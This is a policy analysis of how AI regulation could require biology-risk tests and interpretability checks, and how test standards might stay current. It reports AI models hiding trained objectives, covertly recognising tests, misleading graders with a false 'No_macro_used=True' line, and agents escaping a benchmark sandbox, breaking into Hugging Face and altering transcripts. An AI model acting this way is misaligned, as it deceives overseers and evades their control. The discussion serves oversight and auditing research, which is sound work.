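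Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess the three reports. After merging the alternatives, they had 23 criteria. At least one report met 16 of them partly or fully, and no report met any of the other seven. No report gave an example question from its tests, for instance, or fully described its methods of drawing out the model's ability. Anthropic gave so little detail about a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons that readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure.

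STREAM doesn't specify which test to run, so a developer could meet every criterion while reporting a poor test, though readers would be able to see that it was poor. If two developers followed STREAM but ran different tests, a regulator still couldn't rank their models, but could see from the reports why the results weren't comparable.

### What the missing requirement costs

The most basic problem is that the law sets no minimum, so nobody can say what the least demanding biology testing that satisfies Article 55 would be. Conscientious developers have to guess, while others can start with undemanding tests and wait for the AI Office to object. In its October report, GovAI tries to fill part of the gap by recommending ways to meet the Code's general requirements, including a standard format for reporting how much help a model gives. But some of the recommendations would need new guidance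 from the AI Office or a revised Code.

Even with a minimum, developers' results might still not be comparable, since each developer could exceed the minimum in a different way. Signatories must give the AI Office far more than they publish, including all relevant results, comparisons with human scores where applicable, and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. This helps the AI Office judge one model at a time, but it helps much less in deciding which of ten models to investigate first, or whether the risk from the whole industry has grown since last year.

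The AI Office has started to acquire its own tests. SecureBio (2026) reports that the office chose it, as part of a consortium, to develop biological threat evaluations. Running the same evaluation on every leading model would give the office comparable scores for the first time, but it wouldn't oblige developers to run the evaluation themselves before release.

Competition can also weaken testing without outsiders noticing. A developer might replace its eight-week trial with a one-day benchmark because a rival is about to release a model. The developer would still satisfy the Code if it could defend the benchmark as state of the art, and outsiders might see only that this year's report has a different kind of result from last year's. If other developers did the same, the accepted state of the art might decline.

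The Code and the California law partly guard against this. The Code requires signatories to explain any change to their frameworks in a changelog for the AI Office, and the California law requires companies to publish a justification for any material change. But a company whose framework mentions only "appropriate evaluations" can switch to worse evaluations without changing the framework.

There is little direct evidence of this weakening. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report in which EU officials warned that fierce competition was pushing developers to release powerful models without enough safety testing. McCaslin and colleagues describe teams working under intense time pressure. Both accounts are consistent with weakening, but neither measures it, and it would be hard to measure without a fixed test.

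A vague duty is also difficult to enforce. The AI Office can prove from the documents that a developer filed its report late or left out the random samples. To penalize a poor biology test, it has to prove that the test fell below the state of the art, and the developer can hire experts who disagree. Regulators with limited staff will tend to pursue late or incomplete reports rather than poor tests.

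Enforcement has nevertheless begun. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Uuk reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and what they had changed in response. He also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, who complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and want the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results itself.

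The Commission can evaluate models directly under Article 92 of the Act, and the Future of Life Institute has commented on its draft rules for doing so. A direct evaluation could show that a model is dangerous, but it would not by itself prove that the developer broke its duty to test, because a competent developer can run a reasonable test and still miss the danger.

### Reasons not to require a test yet

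Defenders of the current approach have a good argument that the science isn't ready. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the science of evaluating frontier AI as "not fully mature" and concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability. Developers and users often discover unexpected abilities after release. If no test can establish that a model is safe, a rule that treats a passing result as proof of safety would mislead the public and give developers an official certificate to point to when something goes wrong.

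This argument rules out using a single test as proof of safety. It is weaker against using a test as an alarm, where a high score only leads to a closer look. Regulators can require a useful test before a perfect one exists, as long as they are clear about what a low score means.

A weak compulsory test could also become the most that any company does. A company that currently spends months on a laboratory trial might run the official benchmark instead and tell its critics that it had done what the law required. Laboratory trials are expensive, and executives will ask why the company is paying for more than it has to. Gornet and Maxwell had a similar worry about fairness thresholds.

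That worry would be justified if running the benchmark satisfied the whole duty. The Code could instead add a named test to its existing duty to use state-of-the-art methods, and a developer that ran only that test would still be in breach. The rest of the duty would be as hard to enforce as it is now, so some developers might well do less. But those that currently do almost nothing on biology would have to do more. Which effect is larger depends on how many developers of each kind there are, and the published reports are too uneven to tell.

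The last reason for caution is that publishing a test can help people misuse a model. Published questions and answers about how to fix a failed virology experiment are a troubleshooting guide. Detailed results can also be a problem, because a would-be attacker who reads that a model outperforms virologists at a particular procedure learns which model to use and what to ask it about.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of their public reports and share those details with an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute. The third party then writes a statement for the report. Reed and colleagues suggest that when developers publish example questions, they can often black out the dangerous parts and still let readers see how difficult the questions are. California's law also lets companies redact their published documents to protect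 public safety.

With these solutions, the public can't examine the test. A third party's statement assures readers that somebody competent has looked at it, but they have to trust that the third party was independent and had enough time. Still, the danger comes from publishing the test, not from requiring it. The AI Office already receives confidential material under the Code, so it could require a developer to run a secret test, even though a committee would struggle to put the same test in a harmonised standard.

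## Interpretability checks, where the methods are still changing

Interpretability checks are harder to name in a standard than biology tests, because researchers have changed their minds about the leading methods several times since 2024. A committee that wants a biology test can choose between a benchmark and a laboratory trial, both of which will probably still exist in a few years. Interpretability checks are still needed, though, because a model that recognises a safety test may behave well only during the test.

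### What a check involves

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its answer from them. In an interpretability check, a researcher records these activations and links them to a concept. Because the link could be a coincidence, the researcher then alters the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this with a rhyming couplet. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training favours explanations that lead to a small reconstruction error. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

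FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The first line of the couplet ended in "grab it", and the explanations at that point mentioned "rabbit" before Claude Opus 4.6 had written the second line. The researchers edited the explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the change worked only about half the time.

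### What standards offer instead

The closest international standard is TS 6254, the September 2025 technical specification on explainability. Its summary describes methods that "can be used" to meet people's needs for explanations of an AI system's behaviour and outputs (ISO/IEC, 2025), and "can" in a standard does not impose a requirement. The contents list of the March 2025 draft covers the needs of users, developers, auditors, regulators and the people a system affects. The draft sorts methods by criteria including the audience's expertise and whether the explanation consists of numbers, pictures or text. An annex covers over-interpretation and overly persuasive explanations, which are also problems for interpretability research.

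A bank could use this document to work out how to tell an applicant why its software rejected their loan application. The AI Act's transparency duties have a similar purpose. Providers must make high-risk systems clear enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role. A good explanation of a loan decision is valuable, but it isn't evidence about whether a general-purpose model has aims its developer doesn't know about.

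### A clause written in 2024

In 2024, a committee that wanted such evidence would probably have chosen sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into features in the hope that each feature matches one concept. The committee might have written: "The provider shall train a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and report any features associated with deception."

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the detector's training data. A linear probe was nearly perfect. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on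 the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The Google DeepMind team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods could match them on several tasks. By December 2025 the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

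If the committee had taken two years to publish its clause, the clause would have come into force about a year after Google DeepMind's team lost enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders. A developer following it today would still learn something, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use sparse autoencoder features to confirm hypotheses from their NLAs. But the developer could comply without trying any newer tools.

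Adding a pass mark would have made the clause worse. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) compared sparse autoencoders trained on real language models with ones trained on networks with random weights. In many settings, the two kinds scored similarly on how interpretable their features were and how well they reconstructed activations. A developer could therefore reach the required score without finding anything the model uses.

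A committee that switched to NLAs in 2026 would face the same problem with FVE. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which an NLA's training began with entirely implausible statements about what a small model might be thinking. The finished NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as NLAs that started from plausible statements, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

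The tools also keep changing. Anthropic's interpretability team introduced another method, the Jacobian lens, in 2026, and by October *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) had described a version that recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team had shifted from trying to explain networks completely towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team doesn't yet consider its new monitoring tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many techniques as "poorly understood".

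A committee therefore has a better excuse for not naming a method here than anywhere else in AI testing, but it could still require the check itself. A clause such as "The developer shall examine the model's internal activity for evidence of hidden aims and report the results" would have made sense in 2024 and would make sense now. Developers would have used sparse autoencoders at first and could since have switched to probes or NLAs. The usual drawback of leaving the choice open is that they could also have chosen a weak method on purpose.

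### How well checks find a hidden aim

To test whether a check can find a hidden objective, researchers need a model whose hidden objective they already know. Marks and colleagues made one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which one team trains a model with a secret objective and other teams try to uncover it.

Their model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on invented documents about an academic paper on reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The fictional paper listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, from rewarding chocolate in recipes to penalizing advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An auditor who noticed the chocolate had found only a symptom and still had to work out the underlying objective to win.

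Human research teams played this game first. People can't play it again once they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) repeated it with AI agents as auditors. An agent with chat, training-data and interpretability tools won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training-data search tool were both key to winning. The agents may do less well elsewhere, since Anthropic also used this game to develop them.

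Because an outside assessor may not have access to the training data, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a version of the game without it, using a different agent. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors won between 12% and 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% without them, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any version of the game. The NLAs revealed the motive only when the researchers applied them just before the model's midpoint. NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models. A level 4 rule would have to specify where in the model to look, and the right place could differ between models.

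With success rates this low, a clean result is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and uses a check that finds such aims 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the check finds nothing, the assessor's estimate should fall only to about 8.6%, but if it finds something, the estimate should rise to 100%. It would therefore be a serious mistake for a rule to treat a clean check as proof of safety, though requiring developers to report positive findings could be very useful.

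Methods that don't look inside the model may do better. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An AI investigator then made ten guesses about each model's behaviour. The table shows how often one of the guesses was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
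|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many generated prompts that the model continues as plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts for which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated prompts with the start of the model's answer already written | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that used the models' internals helped on some of the easier models, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model. A rule that required an interpretability check could therefore lead a developer away from a method that works better and needs fewer resources.

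This is a serious objection to requiring interpretability checks alone, but it has limits. The three best methods need more access than an ordinary chat window gives, so an assessor would still depend on the developer to use them. Their advantage also largely disappeared on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from examples and had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. These models are presumably the closest to a capable model that hides something well. Researchers also put all of these behaviours into the models deliberately, so the rates may not carry over to aims that arise by accident.

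### Internal evidence before a release

Developers already use internal evidence when deciding whether a model is safe to release, and they describe some of it in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cites Anthropic's 2025 study of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence on his thinking. In 2026, Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

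In one test, a rigged tool gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 for a sum that equals 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it had been instructed to report tool results accurately, so an observer could reasonably suspect deception. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. They referred to deception only at the point where the model gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much different features influence an answer, supported the finding that the model relied on its own earlier calculation.

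Evidence from Mythos Preview's training was more worrying. The model was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA explanations described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, but the model's written reasoning didn't mention misleading anyone.

NLAs also showed signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. In a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found such signs in 16% of cases, although the model never said that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in a sample of real conversations.

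These percentages are rough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 random points in each response and counted the response as aware if the explanation for any of them referred to a test. In a blackmail scenario, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed. NLAs can also invent details, so the researchers look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other means. The comparison is more reliable than the exact numbers. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the measured awareness stayed the same or fell.

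A regulator who reads that a model took no destructive actions in a test would want to know about the 16%. Anthropic chose to publish that figure, but another developer with the same result could report only that its model had passed. The Code of Practice makes open-ended testing the only compulsory method, so a signatory can probably comply without examining its model's internals, and a company that expects bad results may prefer not to examine them.

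Outsiders can't always make up for this later. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI for six days and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators couldn't query the main model, and neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's own report mentions interpretability.

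Internal evidence might not have been necessary to stop the incident. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running at the time. But written reasoning is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

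### What a rule could require now

Access requirements are the easiest to write without naming a method. A rule could give qualified assessors the right to record a model's activations, alter them, and run the model without its usual chat format. It could also require developers to keep a model available to investigators after a serious incident. These requirements would remain useful even as interpretability tools change.

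Developers will object that their models are valuable and that a leak could be dangerous. Assessors can reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work inside a company and test its safety claims. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, has announced a pilot with OpenAI.

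Assessors would need computing power as well as permission. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens (short pieces of text) for each activation it explains. At 300 tokens per explanation, explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating three million tokens. A right of access might be of little practical use if assessors had to pay for this computing themselves.

Few people have the necessary skills, so the rule would also need to address conflicts of interest. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. An assessor that may soon belong to the company it assesses isn't independent in any ordinary sense, though that doesn't make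 Goodfire's findings wrong.

A second duty would require developers to disclose the checks they have carried out, including the methods, the model version, the parts examined and the results, even when a check found nothing. Redwood Research has proposed a related duty, under which companies would publish reports on how much reasoning their most capable models can do out of sight. Outside evaluators could verify these reports by interviewing staff and giving them a way to report false statements, without seeing how the company builds its models.

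Rules that require developers to disclose the results of interpretability checks should not set a passing score. If a rule allowed signs of test awareness in at most 5% of responses, a developer could train its model until the readings looked harmless. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a 2026 post on Philipp Dubach's blog, warns that rewarding models for harmless-looking readings would make the readings less useful for audits. Developers should therefore also disclose whether they used the results of a check in training.

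A duty to disclose would, by itself, favour companies that never run interpretability checks. A rule could address this by requiring a developer that ran none to explain why it thought they wouldn't be useful. A good explanation could cite *AuditBench* and show that the developer had spent the effort on better prompting methods instead. Other explanations would probably be a standard paragraph about immature science, copied from one release to the next. But an assessor could compare that paragraph with what other developers had found using interpretability methods, and ask why this developer hadn't tried them.

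## Ways to require a test without fixing it for years

A duty to pass a named test is harder to keep current than a duty to provide access or disclose information, which can outlast the tools it applies to. The usual solution is to separate the duty from the choice of test, so that the test can change while the duty stays in force. Other fields do this in several ways, which differ mainly in who chooses the test and how much warning companies get.

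### A standard that points to a list

A committee can write a permanent clause that requires running the tests on a list, and leave the list to somebody who can update it quickly. The clause goes through the slow voting process once.

TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, encrypts data with combinations of algorithms called cipher suites. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocol, and the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps a public registry of the suites. A new suite needs only a public specification and an expert's review to enter the registry, but it needs approval through the IETF's standards process to be marked "Recommended". The text of TLS 1.3 also names one suite that programs must normally support, so that any two programs share at least one. An AI standard could copy this arrangement, with one compulsory test that makes companies' results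 comparable and a longer list that changes more often.

TLS is an imperfect precedent for AI testing because an AI developer may well prefer a weak test, whereas a browser maker gains nothing from weak encryption. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for the hardware and software that encrypt federal agencies' data, is a closer precedent. The standard is short and adopts an ISO/IEC text, while NIST keeps the approved algorithms and many of the testing details in companion documents that it can revise separately. Vendors can't substitute their own algorithms, and accredited laboratories test each product before it gets a certificate.

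The scheme fails if whoever maintains the list is slow or untrustworthy. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. A year later, two Microsoft cryptographers showed that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict its output. NIST did not advise against using it until 2013, after press reports based on leaked National Security Agency documents. NIST could have changed the list much sooner, but nobody made it do so.

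In European standards, the scheme also depends on whether a reference is dated. *Dated and undated references in HTS* (2026), guidance for the bodies that assess construction products, instructs them to apply the exact version cited if the reference has a date, and the currently applicable version if it doesn't. Glass for Europe, a trade association, gives an example of the problem a dated reference can cause. EN 14449, a 2005 standard for laminated glass, cites the 1998 versions of six test standards. Revised versions of all six came out in 2011, but authorities and customers still couldn't require tests under them because the Commission had not cited a new edition of EN 14449. A standard that cited the 2025 edition of a virology benchmark would have the same problem much sooner.

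### A named test "or equivalent"

EU public procurement law lets a buyer name a standard in its specifications if it adds the words "or equivalent". A bidder that uses something else must prove, by any appropriate means, that its product meets the requirement equally well.

The rule comes in large part from a dispute over water pipes in Dundalk, Ireland. The contract required pipes certified to an Irish standard, and only one manufacturer, an Irish one, had the certificate. The buyer refused to consider a bid that used Spanish pipes. In 1988 the Court of Justice held that Ireland had broken the rules on free movement of goods by allowing the contract to specify the Irish standard without adding "or equivalent".

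An AI rule could name the Virology Capabilities Test as a minimum and let developers substitute another test that they prove is at least as good. No developer would then have to depend on the owner of the named test. Companies can already use their own solution instead of a harmonised standard in a similar way, as the European Commission's *Harmonised standards* confirms. But today they compare that solution with a legal phrase such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", whereas under a rule that named a test they would have to compare it with that test.

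Equivalence is much harder to prove for AI tests than for pipes. The obvious method is to run both tests on a set of older models and see whether the alternative flags every model that the named test flags. Suppose the named test flags eight models and the alternative flags all eight. If the models are independent, the highest miss rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

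1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 31%

Getting the figure below 5% would take 59 flagged models, and far fewer than 59 leading models differ enough from one another to count as independent. A regulator would have to rely on expert judgement instead, which a determined company can dispute. The burden of proof is on the company, though, so if the evidence is inconclusive, the company has to run the named test.

If a developer can propose an alternative test after seeing its model's results, it will do so only when the alternative makes the model look better. The regulator should therefore approve alternatives before anyone tests the model.

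### General methods with thresholds for each sector

Medical equipment has long used the layered structure that Bisconti and Galisai propose for AI. A general standard, IEC 60601-1, covers the basic safety of electrical medical devices, and dozens of particular standards add requirements for one type of device each. The one for pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen from light passing through a finger, is ISO 80601-2-61. Its 2017 edition sets an accuracy limit based on the root-mean-square error:

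error = √(sum of (oximeter reading − true value)² / number of readings)

An oximeter's error must be no more than 4 percentage points when true oxygen levels are between 70% and 100%. This level 5 requirement specifies a method and a number, and the committee could write it because the standard covers only oximeters.

The requirement still missed a serious problem. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) found that oximeters failed to detect dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A single overall limit can hide such a difference. If the error is 2 points for 80% of readings and 7 points for the rest, the overall error is √(0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 49), or about 3.6, and the device passes.

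Under this design, a committee of specialists chooses the test and revises it on its own timetable, without reopening the general standard. This works when the subject changes slowly. The oximeter committee could take six years to produce its second edition because human blood did not change in that time. For subjects that change faster, Bisconti and Galisai suggest that general standards could require periodic updates to the libraries of stress tests that providers use. They also suggest that, where nobody yet knows the right threshold, standards could require a staged release, in which more people get access to the system as monitoring finds no problems.

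General-purpose models don't belong to any one sector, so no sector's committee would automatically write their thresholds. Committees would have to form around risks instead, with one for biology and another for cyberattacks.

### A repository kept by the standards bodies

Tamponi and colleagues want CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to maintain a repository of good practice that changes with the field. It would link each risk to suitable tests, metrics and benchmarks and record their limitations. Providers could propose new methods and share their experience with existing ones. The new methods would stay informative (non-binding) until the standards bodies made an official update.

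That condition distinguishes the repository from a compulsory list. A provider could read about a better robustness test within weeks, but no provider would have to run it, and the official update would presumably still need a vote. The repository would therefore update providers' knowledge more than their obligations, although an assessor could use it to ask why a provider had ignored a method that its competitors found useful. It could also provide a shared record of what had failed, which New Zealand's builders lost in 1991.

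Standards bodies can run such a system. The IEC publishes its standard symbols for equipment, including the one on power buttons, in an online database called IEC 60417, and experts appointed by national committees vote on individual changes. However, symbols are simpler than AI tests, and Tamponi and colleagues point to a less encouraging precedent, the OECD's catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, which they describe as out of date.

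A large repository also gives providers more tests to choose from. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and the repository contains ten tests for it, each with a 20% chance of missing it. If the tests are independent, a provider that can try all ten before choosing one has an 89% chance of finding at least one that its model passes.

### Tests that change on a published timetable

Euro NCAP, a programme backed by several European governments, motoring organisations and consumer groups, crashes new cars and gives them up to five stars. It makes the tests harder at regular intervals, and in 2026 it moved to a three-year cycle. Carmakers know the new protocols far enough in advance to design for them.

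A car can lose its rating without changing much. Fiat's Punto earned five stars from Euro NCAP for protecting adults in 2005, but got none when it was tested again in 2017. Buyers therefore need to know a rating's year as well as its stars, and AI scores would need dates for the same reason. Fiat could still sell the Punto because Euro NCAP's ratings only inform buyers, while separate EU rules set the legal minimum.

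Publishing the tests lets carmakers design only for the crashes tested. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation funded by insurers, began testing what happens when the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Four years later it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side, and only one did well enough for a good rating. The Institute responded by rating the passenger's side too, which a programme with regular revisions can do fairly easily.

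Long notice suits cars better than AI, because a carmaker needs years to redesign a body shell, while an AI developer can retrain a model in weeks. If a test stays useful for 14 months after its organisers choose it, and developers get 12 months' notice, it will be useful for only two months of a three-year cycle. An AI programme could revise its tests every year and announce the subjects and thresholds early, but withhold the questions until the day of the test.

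### An outsider who picks the test

A public authority or an independent assessor could choose the tests and not disclose them in advance. The EU's rules on medical devices come close to this. For many devices, the outside body that certifies the manufacturer must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of products against the manufacturer's own documents.

Surprise tests work best if the authority has plenty to choose from. Suppose it has ten biology tests and draws three at random for each model. If a developer has trained its model to do badly on five of the ten, the chance that all three come from those five is only 8%. If it has done this for eight, the chance rises to 47%, so the authority would need to keep adding tests as old ones leaked.

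Governments already have some of what this design requires. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in late 2024, but the companies took part voluntarily. The EU's AI Office has legal power to evaluate models and is acquiring its own biology tests. A government institute is the most natural body to run this design because it can give every company the same tests. But it needs enough specialists, and AI companies can pay them much more.

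Outside assessors have also started working inside the companies. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it. Some risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester with access only to the model can't examine.

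Outside evaluators' access to AI models has grown quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes an earlier arrangement in which invited teams used their own methods to test versions of a model before release. In February and March 2026, METR, a non-profit evaluator, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning.

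### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

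The right to publish is a significant change from METR's earlier terms. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under those terms, they saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked their review, although it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the evaluators had extensive non-public data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold, a judgement developers normally make about their own models.

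OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms for METR and Goodfire.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | How much it chooses |
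|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four claims, such as that training did not reward subversion | Its own tests of the agreed claims |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Its priorities and experiments within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | How to review tests that OpenAI chose |
| Goodfire | The model's internals during training | Its analysis, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

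The assessors have considerable freedom over methods but much less over subjects. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. None of the four projects in the table is about biological weapons. A company that chooses the subject can keep outsiders away from its weakest area, even if they pick every test.

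Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but considers it well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Many safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research, for instance, can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose this and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for dispute resolution and cooling-off periods.

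These arrangements make it hard to surprise a company with a test. METR's staff work at Anthropic on equipment that Anthropic supplied, and OpenAI's assessors work on its premises, so the companies could probably find out which tests the assessors were running. The protection comes from the assessors' access to training data, records and several versions of a model, which would make it easier to notice if a company had prepared narrowly for one test.

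Investigations designed separately for each company are also hard to compare. If METR designs one for Anthropic and a different one for OpenAI, both may be excellent, but a regulator can't use them to rank the companies. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

An embedded evaluation team could run a few tests common to all developers and spend the rest of its time on whatever looks suspicious. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. A rule could specify the claims and let the evaluators choose the tests. That would prevent a developer from offering only the claims it expected to survive testing.

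Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's own independence criteria exclude evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Funding on that scale from the company under evaluation will make financial independence hard to achieve, unless the money passes through a public body or a common fund. All of these arrangements are also voluntary, so a company can decline to renew them.

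### From principles to rules

The most gradual design starts with a principle, such as "test your model adequately for dangerous capabilities", and replaces it with a specific rule once people know enough to write one. The developer chooses the test until the regulator specifies it. To decide when to switch, Schuett and colleagues suggest asking how well experts understand the risk, whether it is clear which behaviour would reduce it, whether companies' incentives match the public interest, how often the rule would need updating, and who could update it fastest.

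In 2024 they answered that evaluation requirements should stay abstract even in voluntary standards. Their main reason was that developers were much better than outsiders at drawing out a model's abilities, and that the best techniques differ between models. They thought reporting requirements could already be quite specific, because regulators knew what information to ask for and companies had reasons to withhold it.

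The argument about drawing out a model's abilities is weaker now, at least where evaluators have employee-like access and can ask the people who trained it. It still applies to regulators who see only a finished product.

Europe's on-road emissions test for cars shows that the design can work, but slowly. A 2007 EU regulation set the principle that cars must meet emissions limits in normal use, and it required the Commission to adapt the official tests if they stopped reflecting real emissions. Binding limits for a road test came only in 2017, two years after the Volkswagen scandal. Without a deadline, a regulator can easily put off naming a test until something goes wrong. Legislators could guard against this by requiring the regulator to name a test within, say, two years or publish its reasons for not doing so.

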